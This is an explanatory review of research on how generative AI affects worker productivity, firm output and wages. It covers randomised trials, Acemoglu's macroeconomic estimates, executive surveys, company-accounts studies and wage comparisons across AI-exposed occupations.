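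With the AI assistant, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more problems an hour. Agents who had been in the job for two months and used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents worked slightly faster with it, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised online trial in early 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. People in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Using it cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised quality by 18%.

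Most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and those who spent longer editing didn't get better grades. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks suited ChatGPT because they didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. They expect smaller gains in real jobs.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials that companies ran in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer offered randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. Many ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks.

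Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who used the tool. If output rises 10% among everyone invited but only half of them use the tool, each user's gain is about 20%. Across 4,867 developers, using the tool raised the number of completed pull requests (code changes submitted for review) by an estimated 26%. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Newer and more junior developers gained more.

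### Experienced developers

Counting pull requests can mislead, because a developer with an AI tool may split the same work into more pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, which evaluates AI systems, avoided this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developers could use AI for each task.

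In a trial with 16 software developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%. The developers knew the code well and used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about other workers or newer tools. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times matters beyond this trial, because surveys of time savings rely on similar estimates.

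METR (2026) ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or a small slowdown.

METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without it. One wrote of avoiding tasks that take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Since the missing tasks are probably those on which AI saves the most time, METR thinks the true speed-up is larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and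 finds a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. March 2025 falls within the period when the trial found a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates than any other group.

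### Other kinds of work

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (aleximas, 2026), by the economist Alex Imas, reviews trials in many fields. One of the largest randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening or to screening supported by AI that reads images. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the ordinary screening group. Cancers that emerged between screenings were also fewer with AI, at 82 compared with 93, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cases. Few workplace trials check quality this thoroughly.

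Office trials have mostly found gains too. A trial with 776 employees at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble found that AI improved the product ideas of both individuals and teams. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) covers trials on an online retail platform with millions of users. Imas reports that AI customer service chatbots raised sales by 16%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%.

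Some trials also test what happens when the tool is taken away. Gálvez, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated people, but most of the gap returned in a later exercise without it. In another trial in Imas's review, 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. The support agents, by contrast, kept some of their gains when the assistant broke down. The assistant had been trained to imitate the company's best agents, which may have helped the others learn more from it.

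### What the trials say about pay

Few of these trials measured what workers earned.

| Trial | Speed | Quality | Amount produced | Pay or income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Minutes per chat | Problems solved, customer ratings | Problems solved per hour | No |
| Writing tasks | Minutes per task | Grades | No | No |
| Developers at three companies | No | Successful builds | Pull requests | No |
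| METR's developers | Hours per task | No | No | No |
| Breast screening | Readings needed | Cancers found and missed | No | No |
| Online retail platform | No | No | Sales | No |
| Kenyan businesses | No | No | Revenue | Profits |

The support agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual earnings. Agents who resolved more problems would have earned more if the targets stayed the same, but not if the company raised them to match. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants earned a set fee plus a bonus for quality, so those who finished sooner earned more per hour. Freelancers who charge by the piece could gain in the same way until clients cut their rates, but salaried employees don't automatically earn more by working faster.

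The Kenyan trial came closest to measuring pay, because a small business owner's profit is also their income. In the five-month trial of 640 entrepreneurs, researchers gave some a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, while struggling owners did 8–10% worse. This is the opposite of the pattern among support agents, perhaps because running a business requires judging which advice to follow.

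### From tasks to the whole economy

To turn task-level results into a forecast, economists use a theorem published by Charles Hulten in 1978:

*gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks*

If letter-writing accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by 0.2%.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, using four inputs:

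- About 20% of the economy's work consists of tasks that AI could do or help with.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the total.
- AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the midpoint between the 40% found by Noy and Zhang and the 14% in an early version of the support-agent study.
- Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

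Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to just over 0.5%, because many tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the early trials. His estimate was still about 0.55% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

The table changes the inputs one or more at a time. The alternatives are illustrations, not forecasts.

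| Assumption | Share of work affected | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Labour savings double | 4.6% | 54% | 1.3% |
| Firms use AI for all the work it could help with | 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| AI could help with half of all work, and firms use it for half of that | 25% | 27% | 3.6% |
| As above, and labour savings double | 25% | 54% | 7.2% |

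*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) ran trials with consultants, analysts and managers, and found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. It projects that workers using AI will be on average 175% more productive on affected tasks over the next decade, and forecasts an overall productivity gain of about 20% over the same period.

Its 20% gain is 20% of work, times a labour share of 57%, times a productivity gain of 175%. This seems to leave out Acemoglu's 23% for adoption. It also uses the productivity gain in place of the cost saving. Someone who is 175% more productive finishes an hour's task in about 22 minutes, a saving of 64%. With that saving, the overall gain is about 7%, or more if people shift towards the tasks that have become cheaper. Including the 23% for adoption cuts it to 1.7%.

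Anthropic estimates AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, based on how people use Claude, while Acemoglu estimates 0.06, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Usage records have no comparison group, so they can't show how long the work would have taken without AI, or whether people would have done it at all.

Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low because AI has improved. The 27% saving comes from trials of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old, and the 20% exposure figure rests on judgements made in 2023, before agents could carry out long tasks on their own. The time savings workers reported in May 2026, 2.2% of all work hours, would alone imply a TFP gain of about 1.2%, before subtracting the cost of the AI. That is more than Acemoglu's ten-year total, though METR's first trial gives reason to doubt such reports, and some of the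 saved time never becomes output.

How quickly firms will adopt AI is harder to judge. In an October 2026 interview cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu accepted that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but said firms were still slow to use them in production.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's estimate omits AI's most important possible effects, above all faster research, which could double the rate of productivity growth. The theorem behind his estimate values savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out discoveries and new products. Even if AI eliminated all labour costs on the 20% of work in his estimate, the gain would be only about 11%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecasts growth of 10–20% a year, according to Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026). Growth that fast would require AI to do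 far more of the economy's work or to speed up invention. Trials of office tasks cannot test either possibility.

### Why task gains may not reach company output

Most jobs combine tasks that AI speeds up with others that it doesn't. Dubach (2026), a technology blogger, estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of software development. If it takes 30% of the time and AI doubles its speed, the whole job takes 85% as long and output rises by 18%. If AI wrote the code instantly, output would still rise by only 43%, because meetings, design and reviews would take as long as before. A company that applies the speed-up on a single task to its whole payroll will therefore greatly overestimate its gains.

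Checking AI's work also takes time, and mistakes that nobody catches do more harm. In a 2023 trial, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25% faster. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than colleagues without it. Real jobs mix both kinds of task, and workers have to find out for themselves which ones AI can handle.

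Gains also depend on who uses the tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that AI note-taking mainly saves time for doctors who were slow at writing notes. In most of the trials, less skilled workers gained the most, but Imas notes that well-paid office workers use AI more in practice. Applying a trial's average gain to the people who use AI could therefore overstate the total gain.

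People may also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers would have needed to write their AI-assisted code by hand. It warns that the result is an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

How employees use the time they save depends on how their employer manages them. Noy and Zhang's participants had good reason to finish quickly, but office workers who hope for promotion may do better by looking busy. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that company hierarchies, targets and incentives can shrink or cancel the gains from AI. They represent part of this effect by multiplying AI's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, but don't estimate the number. Reorganising work also takes time and can lower measured productivity at first, as the J-curve predicts.

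Even a real gain for one company may add little to the economy. If a retailer's chatbot raises its sales 16% by drawing customers from other shops, total output hardly changes.

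## What executives report and what company accounts show

A company can speed up many tasks and still earn no more. To find out whether whole companies have gained from AI, economists survey executives or compare the accounts of companies that do and don't use AI. Executives know their own company but have to guess how it would have done without AI. Comparing accounts avoids that guess, but companies that use AI differ from the rest in many other ways.

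### What nearly 6,000 executives said

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. They used four existing survey panels, run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University.

A central bank's name helps to recruit busy executives. Staff phone American and British executives to confirm their job and company before admitting them to the survey panels, neither of which pays its members. In online surveys that pay members of a rare group to take part, up to 80% of respondents can be impostors. Nearly two-thirds of the British respondents are finance directors, whose job is to know their firm's sales and payroll.

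Yotzov and colleagues also checked the American and British panels against official data. Over about ten years, the growth in sales and jobs that firms reported rose and fell with the national figures. But the economists had first rescaled the survey results to match the official average and variability, so the match confirms only that the panels capture the timing of booms and slumps. Firms' forecasts were also informative, since firms that forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than others went on to grow about 5 points faster. Neither check tests whether an executive can separate AI's effect from everything else that happened to the firm.

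About 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same about staff numbers. Since 69% of firms used AI, at most one in six of those firms reported any effect on productivity.

To average the answers, Yotzov and colleagues counted an effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years and left employment unchanged. The American figure was similar, at roughly 0.1 points a year, while American productivity has been growing by more than 2% a year.

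The bands make these averages rough. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% had to choose between "no impact" and an answer that counts as 2.5%. A firm that plans to cut a third of its staff counts as cutting 7.5%.

Executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, although 60% expect no effect on productivity and 63% expect none on employment. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 American employees on what they expected AI to do at their firms.

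| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| American executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| British executives | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| American employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

The four-country average weights each country by its number of replies, so Germany's roughly 2,500 firms count for more than the 1,000 or so American ones. The American row is the better guide to the United States. It implies a gain of about 0.75 points a year, roughly eight times the annual gain that American executives reported for the past.

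A fall of 0.7% would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The estimate depends on the average cut assumed for each band of survey answers. About 8% of firms expect AI to cut their staff by more than 5%. If those cuts averaged 15% instead of the assumed 7.5%, the overall fall would be about 1.3%.

Executives are better placed than employees to predict staff numbers because they decide whom to hire, so their forecasts are partly plans. But they may know less about how AI affects daily work, since they use it for 1.5 hours a week on average and 28% don't use it at all in a typical week. Their forecasts also leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and any jobs that higher incomes might create elsewhere.

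In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the end of the year they expected 1.4%. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that reduced hiring would account for about two-thirds of the expected reduction. That figure comes only from British firms that expected cuts, and only about a sixth of the British sample received the question.

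### Perceived and implied gains

At the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked nearly 750 executives about AI for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The respondents came from a quarterly survey of American finance chiefs run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, with some extra respondents added. The median firm had 118 employees, and more than half had invested in AI.

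The executives first estimated how much AI had changed output per worker. They also estimated how much it had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment. Baslandze and colleagues used the last two answers to calculate a second measure of productivity:

*implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI*

If a finance chief says that AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 1%, the implied gain in output per worker is 2%, even if they gave a different figure for it.

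| Average gain from AI | Reported directly | Implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The results are almost the same after weighting the firms to match the American economy. The executives answered in bands here too, but the gap remains whether every answer takes the lowest or the highest value in its band.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delay. Better work may take time to increase sales, and customers may not yet pay more for higher quality. They point out that in each of four broad sectors, the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain they expect for 2026, as it should be if gains take a year to reach revenue. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. The explanation will pass a real test only if those executives look back on 2026 and still attribute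 that much revenue to AI.

Executives may instead be overestimating what AI has done, as the software developers in METR's first trial did. Finance chiefs are further from the work than those developers were, and those who approved an AI budget have a reason to believe it produced results.

Baslandze and colleagues call the implied figure measured productivity, but it also rests on the executives' judgement, because no company's books record how much revenue came from AI. An executive who can't trace any sales to AI may answer "little to no change" even if AI did bring in some. The figure can also miss a rise in output per worker if a firm uses AI to produce more but cuts its prices, leaving revenue unchanged.

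Other evidence fits the implied gain of 0.6% better than the 1.8% figure. A gain of 1.8% would account for about four-fifths of US productivity growth in 2025, but productivity was already growing at about 2% a year before generative AI spread. The time that workers said they saved with generative AI rose by 0.6% of work hours between November 2024 and November 2025. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were asked about sales per employee and reported an even smaller gain, about a quarter of 1% over three years. Executives seem to report larger gains when they think about how people work than when they think about sales. The 1.8% figure may describe output still to come, but it is probably too high for output that firms had already sold in 2025.

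Baslandze and colleagues also used growth accounting to split the implied gain. Only about 15% came from capital deepening, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions instead of buying equipment. They call the rest revenue-based total factor productivity (TFP), which includes higher prices as well as greater efficiency because they measured revenue instead of value added.

Implied gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers. Investing to cut labour costs made no clear difference. Some of the gains may therefore have come from winning customers from rivals. The link with reaching customers was weaker when larger firms were given more weight.

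After weighting, the finance chiefs expected AI to reduce American employment by about 0.4% in 2026, the same yearly pace as the 1.2% reduction that American executives in the other survey expected over three years. The 0.4% reduction is about 502,000 jobs, with a margin of error from 78,000 to 925,000. Large firms expected to cut staff and small ones to add a few. The finance chiefs also expected routine clerical jobs to shrink by 2.2 percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, and skilled technical jobs to grow by 1.4 points.

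### Better firms adopt first

Researchers can avoid relying on executives' guesses about AI's effect by comparing the accounts of companies that use AI with those of companies that don't, but any difference may reflect advantages that the AI users already had.

Suppose AI has no effect on productivity in an industry where half the firms are well run and produce $120 an hour per worker, while the other half produce $100. If 60% of the well-run firms use AI and 20% of the others do, AI users will produce $115 an hour on average and non-users about $107, so the users will look 8% more productive.

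In the British data, a firm that pays twice as much per employee as another is about nine percentage points more likely to use AI. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that 71% of European and American firms using AI had a formal system for monitoring their performance, compared with 46% of other firms. The firms using AI were also larger and more likely to have introduced new products or processes.

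Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, matched a yearly survey of about 12,000 EU firms to company accounts for 2019–2024. They tried to account for the advantage AI users already had by looking at similar firms in the United States. For each European firm, they found the five American firms of the same size class and sector that were most similar in investment per employee, innovation, use of bonds or shares to raise money, and performance monitoring. If most of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as a user, whether or not it actually used AI. They assumed that the American firms' decisions don't depend on anything peculiar to the European firm, such as an unusually good manager.

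| Firms using AI compared with others | Productivity | Employment | Pay per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual users, allowing for size class, age, country, sector and year | +16% | +13% | Not estimated |
| Also allowing for investment, profitability, debt and total assets | +3% | +8% | +7% |
| Users predicted from American firms, with all these adjustments | +4% | No clear difference | +3% |

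Controlling for firms' finances removes most of the productivity gap, which confirms that much of it comes from the kind of firm that adopts AI. The 4% estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly 8%. The 4% is a difference in the level of productivity, not in its yearly growth.

The American comparison probably doesn't solve the selection problem. A European firm counts as a predicted user largely because it invests, innovates and monitors its performance, like the American firms that use AI. Innovation and monitoring can raise productivity without AI, and the adjustments cover firms' finances but not these practices. So some of the 4% may come from good management.

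The survey question covered "big data analytics" as well as AI, so a supermarket that analysed its loyalty-card data in 2019 could count as a user. Most of the data also predate the spread of generative AI. The estimate therefore provides little evidence about chatbots or agents.

Productivity gains were mostly in medium-sized and large firms, and were larger in firms that also invested in software, data or training. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gains to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, because productivity rose without job cuts. That inference is weak, since better methods would also let the same staff produce more. The finance chiefs' answers suggest that capital plays only a small part, at least in American firms.

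### Reading AI use from company documents

Large listed companies publish detailed accounts every year, so economists can compare the same firm before and after it adopts AI. The accounts don't show when a firm adopted AI, so two recent studies used language models to look for evidence in company documents.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the annual reports that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where materially false statements are illegal. A model scored each annual report from 510 large firms between 2016 and 2025 on a scale from 1 (no current use of AI) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning that they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances.

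Yu and colleagues then compared each firm with itself over time, allowing for changes common to all firms in a given year. This removes the effect of anything about a firm that stays fixed, such as its industry. Firms did not have higher revenue per employee when their scores were higher. Revenue per employee was about 4% lower when firms were exploring or testing AI than when they made no mention of using it, and showed no clear difference when they scored 4 or 5. The results were similar after allowing for trends in each sector.

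A firm's score depends on what it chooses to write. Apple scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, though it must have used some AI in that time. If many low-scoring firms were using AI without reporting it, a real gain would be harder to see. Yu and colleagues suggest other explanations too, such as slow changes to staffing and bottlenecks in work that AI doesn't speed up. They stress that none of their results shows cause and effect, because a firm's prospects can also influence how much AI it adopts.

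*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), by the central bank economists Rice and Guerrini, covers far more companies, with data on 13,331 listed firms around the world from 2010 to 2025. It uses transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors and take questions. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to classify whether each passage about AI described something the company was actually doing, and the results matched human readers' judgments on 87% of a test sample. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had reported using AI in two consecutive quarters.

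Before they took up AI, adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms. Rice and Guerrini therefore paired 1,296 of them with firms in the same broad sector that never became adopters but had similar size, profit margins, debt and recent growth. They used a form of difference-in-differences to compare the pairs before and after adoption. The table gives separate results for outcomes before and after the quarter in which ChatGPT came out.

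| Adopters' annual growth compared with matched firms (points) | Before ChatGPT | From its release onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the earlier figures as the initial dip in a J-curve, and they think the later ones show AI beginning to replace labour and raise productivity. Over the whole period, the changes in revenue per employee average out to zero. This agrees with Yu and colleagues, whose data also come mostly from years before ChatGPT.

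The later figures are the most relevant to today's AI, but they are uncertain. The rise in revenue per employee could be due to chance, and there is weak evidence that adopters were already diverging from their matches before they started using AI. Matching also can't account for plans that nobody outside the firm knew about. A company that had already decided to restructure might mention AI to investors at the same time, and its slower hiring would then look like an effect of AI. Managers have good reason to talk about AI. Yu and colleagues cite the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose more than sixfold after it announced it would rename itself NewBird AI.

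The slowdown in hiring is better supported. It holds over the whole period even when American technology firms, many of which hired too many people in 2021, are excluded. It is largest among mid-sized firms, with no clear effect among small and large ones. The slowdown is in headcount growth relative to similar firms, so most of these companies may still have been adding staff.

The productivity gains from AI also seem to depend on whether firms build it or buy it. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found only six that compared the two. In one of them, by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli, firms that developed their own AI were still more productive after adjusting for selection, but firms that bought it were not. Most companies buy AI, so an average that includes developers may overstate what a typical employer gains.

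Castellacci argues that estimates differ so much partly because a single label covers the many unrelated ways one firm may use AI. A bought tool can still be valuable if a firm combines it with something its rivals lack. For example, the consultancy KPMG gave a commercially available assistant access to its records of past software projects, which competitors could not buy, and its consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

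### Who receives the gain

Among these researchers, only Aldasoro and colleagues used company data to estimate what happened to pay. Pay per employee was about 3.3% higher at companies predicted to use AI, while productivity was 4.1% higher, or 3.4% higher if measured as value added per employee. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that workers received most or all of the gain.

That could be too optimistic for two reasons. The firms most likely to adopt AI paid more to begin with, and the American comparison may not fully remove this difference. Average pay also rises when a firm replaces clerks with engineers, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. This looks the same as a raise in company accounts, but not in records that follow individual workers, such as Denmark's.

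American finance chiefs estimated AI's effect on labour costs per worker at close to zero in 2025 and about −0.3% in 2026, a year in which they expected AI to raise output per worker by 3%. The people who set budgets were not planning to share that gain through pay. But the 2026 figures are a forecast for one year, and wages often take longer to respond.

The evidence on profits is more positive, but weak. Yu and colleagues found that, outside the technology sector, firms with AI at the core of their business had profit margins 12.6 percentage points higher than when they didn't mention using it. The average margin among all the firms they studied was 12%, so to explain that difference, AI would have had to roughly double a typical firm's margin without raising its revenue per employee. The estimate also rests on only a handful of firms, and rising profits may have let them spend more on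 AI. Among technology firms, the difference was about 5 points. Rice and Guerrini also found higher margins among adopters after ChatGPT's release, but those firms' margins had been moving differently from those of the matched firms before adoption.

The surveys allow a rough check on whether AI could have caused the recent fall in the US labour share, which was 1.2 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If none of the gain reached pay and prices didn't change, the 0.29% gain that executives reported for three years would have lowered the share by only about 0.15 points, and the finance chiefs' implied gain for 2025 would have lowered it by about 0.3 points. The finance chiefs' forecasts for 2026 as a whole implied a gain of 1.8%, which would lower the share by almost a full point on the same assumptions. Gains inside the firms that use AI were therefore too small to lower the share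 much up to 2025, but could do so in 2026 if that forecast was right.

Workers can also lose out without a pay cut. In Rice and Guerrini's figures, about half of the faster growth in revenue per employee after ChatGPT's release came from slower growth in staff. British executives likewise expect to shrink their workforces mainly by hiring less. Much of the loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired, and they don't appear in a firm's accounts or its average pay.

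## Pay in occupations exposed to AI

Company accounts record a firm's total pay, so they can't show whether programmers' wages have fallen behind nurses'. To study that, most economists give each occupation an AI exposure score, then check whether pay has grown differently in high-scoring occupations since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Studies of AI's effect on pay conflict. Two American studies find lower pay in exposed occupations, a third finds higher pay in exposed industries, and a Danish study of chatbot users finds no effect.

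### How an exposure score works

The most widely used exposure score, from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, is the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model could do or speed up. If a job has ten equally important tasks and a model could help with six, the job scores 0.6. The score is based on descriptions of the work, so it doesn't depend on what later happened to pay.

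Economists use the scores in a difference-in-differences comparison. The figures in this example are invented, and pay is adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Hourly pay in 2022 | Hourly pay in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.6 | $30.00 | $30.30 | +1% |
| Gardeners | 0.1 | $20.00 | $20.80 | +4% |

Paralegals' pay grew 3 percentage points less than gardeners', and their AI exposure score is 0.5 higher. Dividing −3 by 0.5 gives an effect of −6 points for a full step from 0 to 1. Few comparisons cover that whole range, so economists often report the gap between occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure. If those occupations scored 0.05 and 0.65, the reported effect would be −3.6 points.

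To compare hundreds of occupations, economists use the same kind of regression as BEA's comparison of industries, but with the exposure score in place of a yes-or-no grouping. The coefficient β is the effect of raising the score from 0 to 1, which is −0.06 in the example.

β can be negative even when everyone's pay rises. The paralegals got a raise, but a smaller one than the gardeners. The method also attributes the whole gap to AI, so a shortage of gardeners that pushed up their pay would produce the same estimate as AI holding down paralegals' pay.

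### Exposure and actual use

A high score means that AI could help with a job, not that anyone uses it, so some economists score occupations by usage records instead. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, measures the share of an occupation's tasks that people have been seen doing with Claude. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report that occupations average 0.17 on this measure and 0.33 on Eloundou's. The correlation between the two measures is 0.65, so they often rank jobs differently.

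Usage scores also have gaps. Chief executives score only 0.03, though 80% of them told Bick and colleagues that they use generative AI at work. Computer programmers score 0.75 and software developers 0.29, although their work overlaps heavily.

Comparing users with non-users in the same occupation shows how AI affects a user's pay, but misses effects on the whole occupation, such as employers offering all translators less because AI can translate. Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones captures those effects, but also captures all other changes in those occupations since 2022.

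### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared AI users with non-users in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

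Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT's release, and their earnings, hours and hourly wages grew no differently afterward. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users, among people who reported large productivity gains or in any of the 11 occupations. Employment and total pay grew no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. RFBerlin, the institute that published the study, reports in its summary, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, that 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

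This is the best evidence on the pay of people who use AI, because the earnings come from official records. Interest rates and opportunities for remote work are also unlikely to explain the result, because they are much the same for users and non-users in the same occupation.

The Danish study could not rule out pay gains of less than 2%. American workers who use generative AI report saving between 5% and 6% of their hours. If Danish users saved as much and a third of the gain reached their pay, they would earn just under 2% more.

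Makridis and Johnston object that Humlum and Vestergaard's study leaves out AI's effects on whole regions and industries. They add that pay in Denmark may not adjust because collective agreements cover about 82% of workers there, compared with about 12% in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that most workers in the 11 occupations negotiate pay with their employer every year, and that they found no effect even where pay setting is flexible. The age of the data is a bigger limitation, because AI agents spread after 2024.

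Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to raise the average. People often change occupation for better pay, so we can't attribute all 12 points to AI.

### Lower pay in exposed American occupations

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, used Eloundou's scores to compare American occupations in industries that rely heavily on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. Their data on all workers' pay come from BLS's yearly survey of employers and cover 2018 to 2025. Their data on new jobs come from Revelio, which compiles online CVs and job advertisements, and run to June 2026.

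| Outcome | Occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure, relative to the 10th |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2024 | −6.7% |
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Starting pay in new jobs, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Workers who leave their employer in a year | −3.0 points |
| Workers who move straight to another job in a year | −2.8 points |
| Employment | No clear change |

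Starting pay fell most in junior jobs, where it was 7.5% lower by 2026. It was 3.2% lower in mid-level jobs, and the 1.8% fall in senior jobs could be due to chance. Pay fell for junior workers in every age group, and the estimated fall was largest for those over 40. The fall was also larger at companies with more than 250 employees than at small ones.

### Could remote work or interest rates explain the fall?

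Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. If pay in those jobs lagged for another reason, perhaps because employers began hiring in cheaper places, researchers studying AI exposure could mistake the lag for an effect of AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler pointed out this overlap in a 2026 paper on hiring.

Azar and colleagues measured the share of each occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT's release, and allowed for pay to change differently in remote-friendly occupations. This reduced the estimated average fall in pay from about 5.5% to 4.6% in the BLS data, but increased it slightly in the Revelio data, from 5.4% to 5.8%. Remote work therefore seems to explain little of the fall, though the share of advertisements offering it is a rough measure.

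Interest rates are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Federal Reserve raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots arrived, and higher rates hit technology and finance hard. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of the research, calls the link between AI exposure and sensitivity to economic conditions a central concern.

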